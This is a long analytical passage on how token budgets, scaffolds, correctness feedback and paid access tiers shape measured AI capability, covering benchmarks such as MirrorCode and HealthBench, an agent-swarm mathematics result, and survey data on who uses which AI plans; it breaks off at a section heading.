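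According to Epoch AI, many coding benchmarks limit spending to $1–$10 per task, even if the work would take a person weeks. The original MirrorCode study allowed a billion tokens per attempt, and more for the largest programs. The current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days. One run on a large program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. A $10 cap would have stopped that run after about 4% of its spending, and it would have been recorded as a failure. Under strict scoring the full run failed too, because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed one about an obscure date command.

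The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, and that no model solved any of the largest tasks. But the benchmark's paper, quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 466*, counts at least one perfect run for 17 of the 25 programs and says Claude Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a program of 61,000 lines. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that the paper, like Epoch AI's account of gotree, sometimes calls a near-perfect version a success. Four of the programs without a perfect run had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests.

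MirrorCode gives some idea of what models can achieve with a very large budget, but a solve rate at one budget can't show how much they would have achieved with a smaller one. Newer models weren't always cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. Since MirrorCode's target programs are open source, the models have probably seen the original code in training. Models rebuilt several programs for which Epoch AI found no sign of memorisation, and failed on some where it found signs, but Epoch AI can't rule out that memorisation helped.

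### When more spending doesn't help

Other tests found almost no benefit from a larger cap. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise that a network of government AI institutes published in January 2026. The cybersecurity part tested two openly available models, which the institutes labelled Model E and Model F, on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 easier tasks of Intercode. The models attempted each task ten times.

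Model E hit the cap of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but its success rate barely changed when the institutes doubled the cap to five million. It had been using its tokens without getting closer to a solution. The institutes also used the logs to calculate success at smaller budgets and found that Models E and F had both reached diminishing returns before one million tokens. Model F hit the cap in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs, because it usually called a tool for giving up long before then.

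So a run that ends at the cap doesn't prove that the cap was too low. To find out, an evaluator has to raise the cap and see whether the score changes. Five million tokens is also far below the range in which AISI found its late successes. AISI writes that until recently extra budget rarely changed results, because many models lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, and that frontier models began to change this in November 2025. Model E may have been weaker than the models in AISI's own tests, but its identity is secret, so readers can't check.

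Spending more on coding tasks doesn't reliably bring better results. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified problem and ranked the four runs from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

This is weaker evidence about budgets than it appears, because the agents decided how many tokens to use. A run that goes wrong early often uses more tokens as the agent tries to recover, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if someone had stopped the longer runs earlier. It does show that high token use is no sign of good work. On the 100 problems that all eight models failed, Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens per problem than on the problems that all eight solved, whereas GPT-5 used less than half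 a million more.

Extra reasoning can make answers worse. Bai and colleagues link their results to research on inverse scaling, including a 2025 paper by Gema and colleagues, in which longer reasoning can amplify distractions and misleading patterns. McFadyen and colleagues' main curves can't show this harm because they credit the best answer so far.

Gains can also shrink without disappearing. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code for graphics chips. Every solution to these problems gets a numerical score, and there is always room to improve. They compared the best solutions at different budgets and converted the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning.

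The baseline was an agent that starts from scratch each time and keeps its best attempt. If one group makes n independent attempts and another makes m, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the odds that it comes from the first group are n to m. Ten times as many attempts therefore give odds of 10 to 1, or a lead of 400 Elo points. Several agents beat this rate at first because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four were still improving, but more slowly than this when results were pooled across the problems, so starting afresh would have improved results more for the same budget. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens led a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of the time.

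Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern among people. In seven programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, leading contestants gained more with each doubling of the time spent. They see this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem while agents don't. The comparison probably overstates people's late gains somewhat, because it includes only the top 50 finishers in each contest, and people who improve late are more likely to finish near the top.

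Two studies from October 2026 also found limits to what larger budgets achieve. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a token budget in which to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable tools. Some agents did much better when allowed to exceed the budget, but many poor results came from agents that had never used it up. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza et al., 2026) found that teams beat single agents at three to seven times the cost, but that adding agents beyond four to write or check code brought little improvement.

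### Which tasks benefit

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as it can in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics. HealthBench scores, which stayed flat as compute increased, fit this explanation because an agent cannot test its advice to a patient. McFadyen and colleagues say the scores may also have stayed flat because the answers depend on medical knowledge that the model either has or lacks, or because the model that graded them did not recognise further improvement.

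Two of the other benchmarks fit this pattern less well. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 12 points although the models had no tools to check their work, and the long trajectories consisted largely of many short attempts at an answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents can run the code, yet scores barely changed beyond the usual budget. More tokens are of little use once a model has settled on an answer, even one it could test, which helps explain this result. Without feedback, 92% of SWE-Bench Pro trajectories stopped because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 8% ran out of tokens, compared with 34% on Terminal-Bench.

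Larger budgets therefore help most on long tasks that give the agent useful signals along the way, provided the model is good enough to act on them. Cybench also gives such signals, but Model E did no better on it with extra tokens. Performance improves much less on short questions and on advice that is hard to check. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest gains at high budgets may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

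The effect of larger budgets is less clear for office work. In *OfficePrism* (November 2026), a benchmark of business tasks, the highest accuracy didn't require the largest budget. The model Kimi K3 reached the top group in one scaffold with about half the steps that a simpler scaffold needed for similar scores, although the scaffolds count steps differently.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks and includes several models released since September 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 45.9%, using 10.2 million output tokens, apparently for the whole set. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 43.4% with 21.5 million, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.6% with 5.1 million. Claude Opus 5.5 used about four times as many output tokens as GPT-6 Astra and solved one more task. The three models ran in different scaffolds and at one effort setting each, so the scores don't show how much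 any of them would gain from a larger budget.

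## What tools, feedback and teams of agents add

A model's results depend on how it uses its tokens as well as on how many it uses. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. Changing only the scaffold shifted one Claude Opus model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. The most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Some scaffolds use more tokens than others, so part of such a difference in accuracy may come from the extra tokens.

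In coding, the gap between scaffolds seems to have narrowed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects scores from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more elaborate one. The benchmark may now be too easy to show what a better scaffold adds.

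### Tools and memory

Tools help most when a model lacks something it could look up, calculate or test. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to forecast which of four papers would be cited most, which award a paper would win, what a given professor would work on next, and how well AI models would score on benchmarks. The researchers froze the evidence at a cutoff date and graded the forecasts against what happened afterwards. Each model answered once from the prompt alone and once as an agent that could run commands and Python code on an offline folder of earlier papers and results.

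With tools and up to 50 messages, average accuracy on the questions about professors rose from near zero to about two-thirds. It rose by about 10 points on citations and hardly changed on awards. The benchmark forecasts were nearly all correct with or without tools.

The result for professors mostly reflects access to their publication records. Without tools, a model couldn't open these records and had to answer from memory. Scores were near zero, which is worse than random guessing on multiple-choice questions, so many models probably declined to name anyone or gave an unusable answer. For awards, the agents had a similar folder of past papers and prizes, but it apparently contained little that helps predict a committee's choice.

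Raising the limit from 15 messages to 50 added between 12 and 29 points, depending on the model, but the increase in token use varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 25 points and used nearly six times as many tokens. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points with about a third more tokens, and almost all of that gain came by 30 messages. Some of the improvement came from more runs reaching an answer. Ye and colleagues had another model review 1,759 agent runs, and 29% of them had hit the message limit without an answer, most often because the agent kept repeating the same steps. The agents often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and at low limits several did no better than the same model without tools.

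Long runs also depend on memory. McFadyen and colleagues used summaries to continue runs past the context window, but any detail missing from a summary is lost unless the model can find it in its files. Every run used summaries, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed.

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a system that starts with only a command line and automatically improves its own scaffold. Long-term memory added 5.6 points to the system's score and tools added 3.3, while written instructions on their own lowered it by 2.3. Ye and colleagues also found instructions unreliable, since a more detailed prompt tended to help Claude models but had little effect on GPT models or made them slightly worse.

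### Second answers and correctness feedback

A model that can submit more than one answer has a chance to correct its mistakes. After each submission, McFadyen and colleagues invited the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In runs without feedback, the software told the model only that its answer had been saved. Runs with feedback ended at the first correct answer. Averaged over both conditions, later submissions raised the share of problems solved above the first-try level by between 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

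Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models answered about 24% of the questions correctly on the first try, and further submissions raised this by 9 points without feedback and 25 points with it. Without feedback, 98% of trajectories ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. Without tools, the models had little basis for doubting an answer that looked right. Successful trajectories took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, which suggests that feedback helped by keeping the search going rather than shortening it.

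On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether models eventually succeeded. Agents on the coding and mathematics benchmarks can run code, so they can find many errors themselves. On Terminal-Bench, feedback mainly made the improvement come sooner. Models made 90% of their total gain within 5 submissions with feedback and within 14 without it.

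Resubmission also added 14 points on HealthBench, where scores had barely moved when the token budget grew 625-fold. These results are compatible because models made nearly all of the 14-point gain within three submissions, and a few short answers use few tokens. For the resubmission analysis, the researchers also replaced HealthBench's partial credit with a pass mark, so a slight improvement in an answer near that mark could count as a full success.

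Like the capability curves, these figures count a task as solved if any submission is correct, so they overstate what a user gets without a way to pick out the right answer. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, using a second model to choose the best answer closed much of this gap on some benchmarks.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their existing trajectories to compare one long trajectory with several shorter ones on the same total budget. For example, with a budget of ten million tokens, they compared the success rate of one trajectory at ten million tokens with the chance that at least one of ten trajectories had succeeded by one million tokens each. The table shows the gains from splitting the budget at each benchmark's cap, alongside the gains from resubmission.

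| Benchmark | Resubmission without feedback | Resubmission with feedback | Splitting the budget ten ways | Total budget at which splitting starts to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 18.9 points | about 219,000 tokens |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 | about 23,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
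| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 9–10 million |

Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps most on short questions. A model that has settled on a wrong answer tends to stick to it, and a fresh start gives it a chance to try a different approach. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting becomes worthwhile when each attempt has only about 22,000 tokens. On coding and mathematics tasks, every new attempt has to repeat the early work of reading files and trying ideas, and a short attempt may run out of tokens before it makes progress. On FrontierMath, splitting isn't worthwhile until each attempt has close to a million tokens.

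Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into shorter attempts on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. That benchmark has only twelve tasks, and each comparison across generations rests on six models. But the direction is consistent, and it fits the finding that newer models benefit more from long trajectories.

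Agents in a team can also exchange results as they work, which independent attempts cannot do. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) describe how they and their colleagues tested 180 agent configurations at Google Research. Coordination greatly improved performance on tasks that agents could split up and work on in parallel, but lowered it on tasks that had to be done step by step. The benefit also depends on the model. In Starace's tests, teams of Anthropic models beat a simple single-agent loop on the harder questions, but teams of other companies' models did not.

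### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force.

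OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that, for the run, the company gave a new internal model, more capable than its public GPT-6 Astra, all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message each other. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite.

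One group of nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and proved that those can break down too. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared the staff to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups. The Navier–Stokes solution came 88 hours after the first agents started.

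The agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. That averages about 13 million output tokens for each of the 10,000 agents, so the scale came mostly from the number of agents. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. Neither calculation includes input tokens, and the internal model's running cost is unknown.

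GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Lean rules out gaps in the argument, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians asked, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. OpenAI describes the translation as a step after the search for a proof, and doesn't say whether Lean also gave the agents feedback during the search.

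The run shows what a strong model, a large team and a large budget can do together, but not how much each contributed. OpenAI has published no comparison with a smaller team or an older model on the same problem, and partway through the run it switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further. The Euler proof suggests that the model could do a great deal with a hundredth of the agents. OpenAI's researchers hadn't known what to expect. One of them, Noam Brown, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026).

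The proof also relied heavily on earlier human work, Quanta Magazine reports, using a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The effort began after OpenAI heard rumours about related work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been using tools from OpenAI and others. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw this work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

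### The model's ability or the system's

When a model succeeds only inside a scaffold, people disagree about whether the ability belongs to the model or to the whole system. A good reason to credit the model is that many scaffolds contain no knowledge of the task. A hundred lines of code that pass commands back and forth can't repair a program by themselves. Replacing the model while keeping the scaffold also changes the results a lot. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that in one scaffold, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. On this view, a scaffold is like the pencil and paper a mathematician may need for a long calculation, and people still credit the mathematician with the result.

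The comparison is no longer valid when the scaffold supplies more of the reasoning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI in cyberattacks, describes a test in which the scaffold accounted for nearly all of a very small model's success at finding a planted target. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) found that the same model produced only plans in a weak scaffold but produced working methods for selecting training data in a strong one. But a detailed scaffold may give the model a method it would otherwise have had to discover. The test then measures whether the model can carry out and adapt a method rather than invent one.

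*The Master Key Hypothesis* allows for abilities that only the right prompt brings out, but its definition still requires a model to keep performing well when the wording of the question or prompt changes slightly, so success that depends on one exact set-up wouldn't qualify. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes testing how much of an ability is the system's own by removing the scaffold in stages. In its example, two systems both score 80% at recalling facts, but as their support shrinks, one falls to 65% and the other to 20%. Only the first has much ability of its own. This test works well for memory but poorly for skills that need tools. A coding agent that can't open any files will fail at most repairs, but that doesn't show that it lacks the skill to make them.

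Researchers can instead vary the model and the scaffold separately on the same tasks, as *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does. This shows which matters more within the range tested. It can't always show how much each contributes to a score, because the effect of a scaffold varies from one model to another, as Starace found. If a scaffold adds 5 points to one model and 25 to another, researchers can't subtract a fixed amount to find the score of the model alone.

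The most defensible position is that a model has a range of abilities and that measured performance belongs to the model and scaffold together. Only the combination matters to someone choosing a product, but someone judging risk has to consider both parts. A developer that tests a model in a poor scaffold may miss abilities that others will draw out later with a better one. And if the scaffold supplies much of the ability, restricting access to one model offers less protection, because an attacker can put a weaker model into the same scaffold.

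Correctness feedback makes it even harder to tell how much credit the model and the scaffold each deserve, because it adds information that comes from neither. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. An attacker trying to break into a computer also finds out whether the attempt worked. In these cases nobody needs to know the answer in advance, and a high score with feedback is a fair guide to what a user could achieve.

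On Humanity's Last Exam, the feedback comes from an answer key. A scientist with an open question has no such key, so the 16 points that feedback added on the exam overstate the model's ability. Coding falls in between. SWE-Bench Pro's feedback comes from tests that its designers had already written, but a programmer building something new often has to write the tests first, and a program can pass incomplete tests and still be wrong.

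## Who can use which level of AI

An access tier is a level of service that determines which AI model people can use, how long it can reason, and whether it can work as an agent. Few people set a token cap or choose a scaffold themselves, because the company makes these choices for each plan it offers. A tier can be free, paid, restricted to approved users, or internal to a laboratory.

### What each tier includes

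More Americans use ChatGPT each week than any other AI service, so its plans show what most people can choose from. The table lists those plans as of October and November 2026, along with OpenAI's pay-per-token service for developers. OpenAI has since released newer GPT-6.2 models. Codex is its agent for programming, and ChatGPT Work handles other tasks.

| Tier | Models | Reasoning | Agent tools |
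|---|---|---|---|
| Free | GPT-6 Luna | One "Think" option | Limited Codex and ChatGPT Work, on desktop |
| Plus, $20 a month | GPT-6 in chat; GPT-6 Astra in Codex and ChatGPT Work | A choice of effort levels | More Codex and ChatGPT Work; Dots since December |
| Pro, $100 to $500 a month | Adds GPT-6 Astra in chat | Adds a "Pro" level | Longer sessions; Dots |
| Pay per token | Any model OpenAI sells to developers | The developer's choice | Any scaffold the developer builds |

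OpenAI's *Pricing* lists unlimited text chats with GPT-6 for free users. These chats use GPT-6 Luna, and the free plan excludes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In the previous generation, Luna was the model designed for speed and Sol was the flagship, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). A free user and a subscriber can therefore both truthfully say they have tried GPT-6, even though they used different models.

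Without extra reasoning, the free plan has a context window of 27,000 tokens, which leaves room for about 12 pages of the user's own text. The small three-turn security audit described earlier would have filled about 70% of that window. For harder questions, free users can press a Think button, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026 to give the model more time (*Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*). This is the only reasoning mode on free accounts, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). The Go plan costs $8 a month, allows more uploads and more messages with tools, and may show advertisements.

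Plus subscribers get GPT-6 in ordinary chats and the more powerful GPT-6 Astra in Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request. OpenAI first offered them in September on more expensive plans and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

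OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Above $100, the extra money mostly buys more use of the same models. The $500 plan also includes "Ultrafast" versions of two models, which use up the monthly allowance at eight times the standard rate.

Company plans show most clearly how an allowance works as an inference budget. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* estimates that a worker with a standard seat can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in Codex or ChatGPT Work every five hours, or 250 to 2,000 to the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The ranges are wide because long tasks use far more of the allowance than short ones. One Astra message uses about as much as 45 to 50 Luna messages. The advertised "virtually unlimited" access covers only instant chat, not reasoning or agents.

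Developers can avoid plan allowances by paying for each token. They choose the model, the effort level and the scaffold, and their budget depends mostly on what they are willing to spend. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a single run of ten million tokens can cost more than a month of ChatGPT Plus. Subscribers can do something similar on a smaller scale by buying extra credits for Codex and ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI charges according to the tokens each task uses.

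Some levels of AI access require approval as well as payment. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in those two fields. Fable users should therefore see about the same ability as Mythos users on most other work. OpenAI also has restrictions, though narrower ones. It requires approval for a version of Astra set up for legal work and offers its Rosalind life sciences research models only to select Enterprise customers.

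Access can also change suddenly. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had started as a preview for OpenAI's partners and selected organisations. An earlier version of Fable had been offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June because of US export controls.

The top tier consists of models that only a laboratory's own staff can run. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was one of them, and no subscription includes 10,000 agents. Outsiders learn about this tier mainly from what the companies choose to announce.

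### How many people use each tier

In March 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 American adults. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) shows that half had used an AI service in the past week. In the full results (Ipsos, 2026), 62% of these users said that even on their busiest day they had given AI only one or two quick tasks, while 6% had relied on it heavily. Only 9% of these users had ever used an AI system that completes tasks autonomously. That is between 4% and 5% of all adults, not counting anyone who had used such a system before but had not used AI in the past week.

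AI use has grown quickly since then. The share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. In a separate tracker, Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026), weekly use rose from 52% of adults in February to 65% in May. Epoch AI and Ipsos surveyed another 2,015 adults in October, but the results don't extend the six-day trend. According to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the highest answer is now "5 or more days" and several other questions have changed too.

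Estimates of how many people pay range from 3% to 22%, largely because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US households that pay for AI | February 2026 | 3% |
| US adults who pay for ChatGPT themselves | March 2026 | 4% |
| US adults with paid ChatGPT through an employer or school | March 2026 | 3% |
| US adults who pay for Microsoft Copilot themselves | March 2026 | 5% |
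| US adults with paid Copilot through an employer or school | March 2026 | 10% |
| Consumers in US internet households who use any paid version | April–June 2026 | 22% |
| ChatGPT's weekly users who subscribe | July 2026 | about 6% |

The household figure comes from the Bank of America Institute's analysis of payments by the bank's customers. An NPR story in June, Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), reported the figure and a rise of about 10% in the number of paying households in a year. The 22% comes from Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free* and includes people whose employer pays. The last row is calculated from Axios's figures of more than 50 million ChatGPT subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users.

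The bank and survey figures are not quite consistent. If one adult pays, the whole household counts as paying, so the share of households should normally be larger than the share of adults. Yet the share of adults paying for ChatGPT alone in the survey was larger than the share of households paying for any AI in the bank's data. The bank's customers may be unusual, or its data may not include subscriptions that people buy through Apple or Google.

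Survey respondents may also misjudge which plan they have. Among those with access to a paid ChatGPT plan, a quarter told Ipsos that they had Pro, and another 30% weren't sure. But CBS News, using data from the bank PNC, reports that the vast majority of paying households spend $20 a month. Employers may have bought some of the Pro plans, but many people probably picked the wrong name. The Copilot figures are also hard to interpret, because they include people who get Copilot as part of Microsoft 365. An assistant inside Word or Excel is a paid AI service, but it may be very different from a coding agent that runs for hours.

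Many people can't tell which level of AI they are using. When Ipsos asked AI users how often a service had switched them to a slower or less capable version, 25% didn't know. These users could easily blame AI in general for a weaker model's mistake.

Employers provide AI to a large minority of the people who use it for work. Of the March survey respondents who had used AI for work, 33% used a service their employer paid for or provided, 50% used a personal subscription or no subscription, and 11% used both kinds. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that 76% of workers with an employer's plan used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of people who paid for their own plan and 38% of free users. Epoch AI can't tell whether the plans led people to use AI at work or whether people who already did so asked for plans.

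A second poll, in July 2026, covered only employed adults and broke access down by occupation. Epoch AI asked 469 people who had used AI for work in the past week what type of plan they mostly used for each service, and counted those with both employer and personal plans as having employer-provided access. Some occupation groups had as few as 49 people, which gives a result of 50% a margin of error of at least 12 points. The poll can therefore show large differences, such as between engineers and service workers, but can't reliably rank similar occupations.

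In the same poll, reported in Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 57% of workers who design computer systems or software use AI for that task, compared with 25% of workers who maintain records. Even in software design, only 10% hand all or nearly all of the task to AI. For the other nine tasks the share is below 7%, so even among people who use AI at work, few have watched it do a whole job.

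### How much the difference matters

James Landay, a cofounder of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, doesn't see a big difference between free and paid AI, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into their free plans (Eadicicco, *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, CNN, February 2026). At the time, for example, Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it said came closer to the Opus models it offered only to subscribers.

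OpenAI's free plan has changed quickly since then, which supports his argument. In February, using Codex generally required a paid plan. By June, free users could send ChatGPT's default model ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker one. In July they got access to GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex and ChatGPT Work. In August they got unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, only about a month after subscribers got Sol. By November, free users were chatting with a GPT-6 model.

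Other experts in the same CNN story disagree. Emily DeJeu, who teaches AI in business at Carnegie Mellon University, said it was "misguided" to judge AI's abilities from free services alone. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the free version to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid version to a seasoned one. He said free AI could give surprisingly good advice, but nobody would want it as their attorney or even their paralegal.

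Landay's view is more convincing for short questions than for long tasks. On HealthBench, models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, so a subscriber who asks about a rash may get little from a larger allowance, although a stronger model could still help. An ordinary free chat can't complete a task that needs several million tokens, and limited access to Codex may not be enough either. The features do reach the free plan quickly, but tend to come with a smaller model and a tighter limit.

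Price also doesn't explain everything. According to Axios, frontier users have better tools, earlier access and "hundreds of hours of trial-and-error", while most people don't know what to do with advanced AI even where it is free. A skilled user knows to give an agent the whole code base and tests it can run, and to start again when it gets stuck. The measurements of scaffolds and feedback showed that choices like these can change a model's results as much as a larger budget can.

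Neither Axios nor the surveys separate the effect of skill from that of price. The surveys do show that most people use AI for undemanding tasks. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the two most common uses of chatbots were searching for information and doing tasks at work. But a person who never opens Codex may lack the skill to use it, or may have no software to fix. A fair test would give free and paying users the same model and allowance and compare what they achieve.

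### The gap as a delay

What only heavy spenders can do today usually becomes cheap later. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold each year. If a result costs G times what someone can afford, the wait until they can afford it is

t = ln(G) / ln(13) years.

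If costs fall at Epoch AI's rate, a tenfold cost gap closes in about 11 months, a 100-fold gap in 1.8 years and a 1,000-fold gap in 2.7 years. Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree cost $251. At that rate, an equally good run would cost about $19 after a year, slightly less than a month of ChatGPT Plus.

The rate is an average, and individual cases vary a lot. In Epoch AI's own example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price fell 750-fold, or more than 80-fold a year, a rate that would close a 100-fold gap in about a year.

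Prices also fall from one model to the next. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

As everyone else catches up, people at the frontier also advance, because falling costs let them do more with the same money and they get new models first. AISI estimated that, at a fixed token cap, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend continued for 1.8 years, the time it takes for today's performance to become 100 times cheaper, the best models would handle tasks about 24 times as long. A person who always sees AI 1.8 years late could therefore watch it improve rapidly and still greatly underestimate the current frontier.

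The 13-fold rate comes from benchmark scores, so it may not apply to long agent tasks. A developer can often train a small, cheap model to match an older, larger one on short questions, but on a task that takes days, the small model may get stuck and never succeed, however cheap its tokens are.

The evidence on whether long runs are getting cheaper is mixed. On MirrorCode, running costs rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 but fell between two Claude Opus models. That comparison doesn't hold program quality constant, so the cost of reaching a given quality may have fallen in both cases. McFadyen and colleagues found efficiency gains in newer models, but not on every benchmark. Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the other demands of long tasks, especially the time a person needs to check the work.

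Companies also decide how much of a cost reduction to pass on. When OpenAI reopened its $200 plan to new customers in autumn 2026, it kept the price but lowered the included usage, attributing this to its increasingly efficient models. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told NPR that a free version would probably always exist. He made no such promise about its eventual successor, a personal assistant that works while the user is away, because it might be too expensive to run for free. Dots, which already do some of this work, moved from the expensive plans to the $20 plan in about three months. A lower price for Mythos 5.2 wouldn't help someone whose organisation Anthropic hasn't approved.

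## Whether access explains why experts and the public disagree about capability

The claim that unequal access explains why experts and the public disagree about AI's abilities has four premises:

1. Experts use AI systems at larger budgets than the public does.
2. People judge AI by what they have used.
3. Experts believe AI can do more than the public thinks it can.
4. The difference in budget and access causes the difference in belief.

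Even if experts have better access to AI and a higher opinion of it, the access may not have caused the opinion. A love of programming, for instance, could lead someone both to buy a coding agent and to admire it.

### Karpathy's two causes

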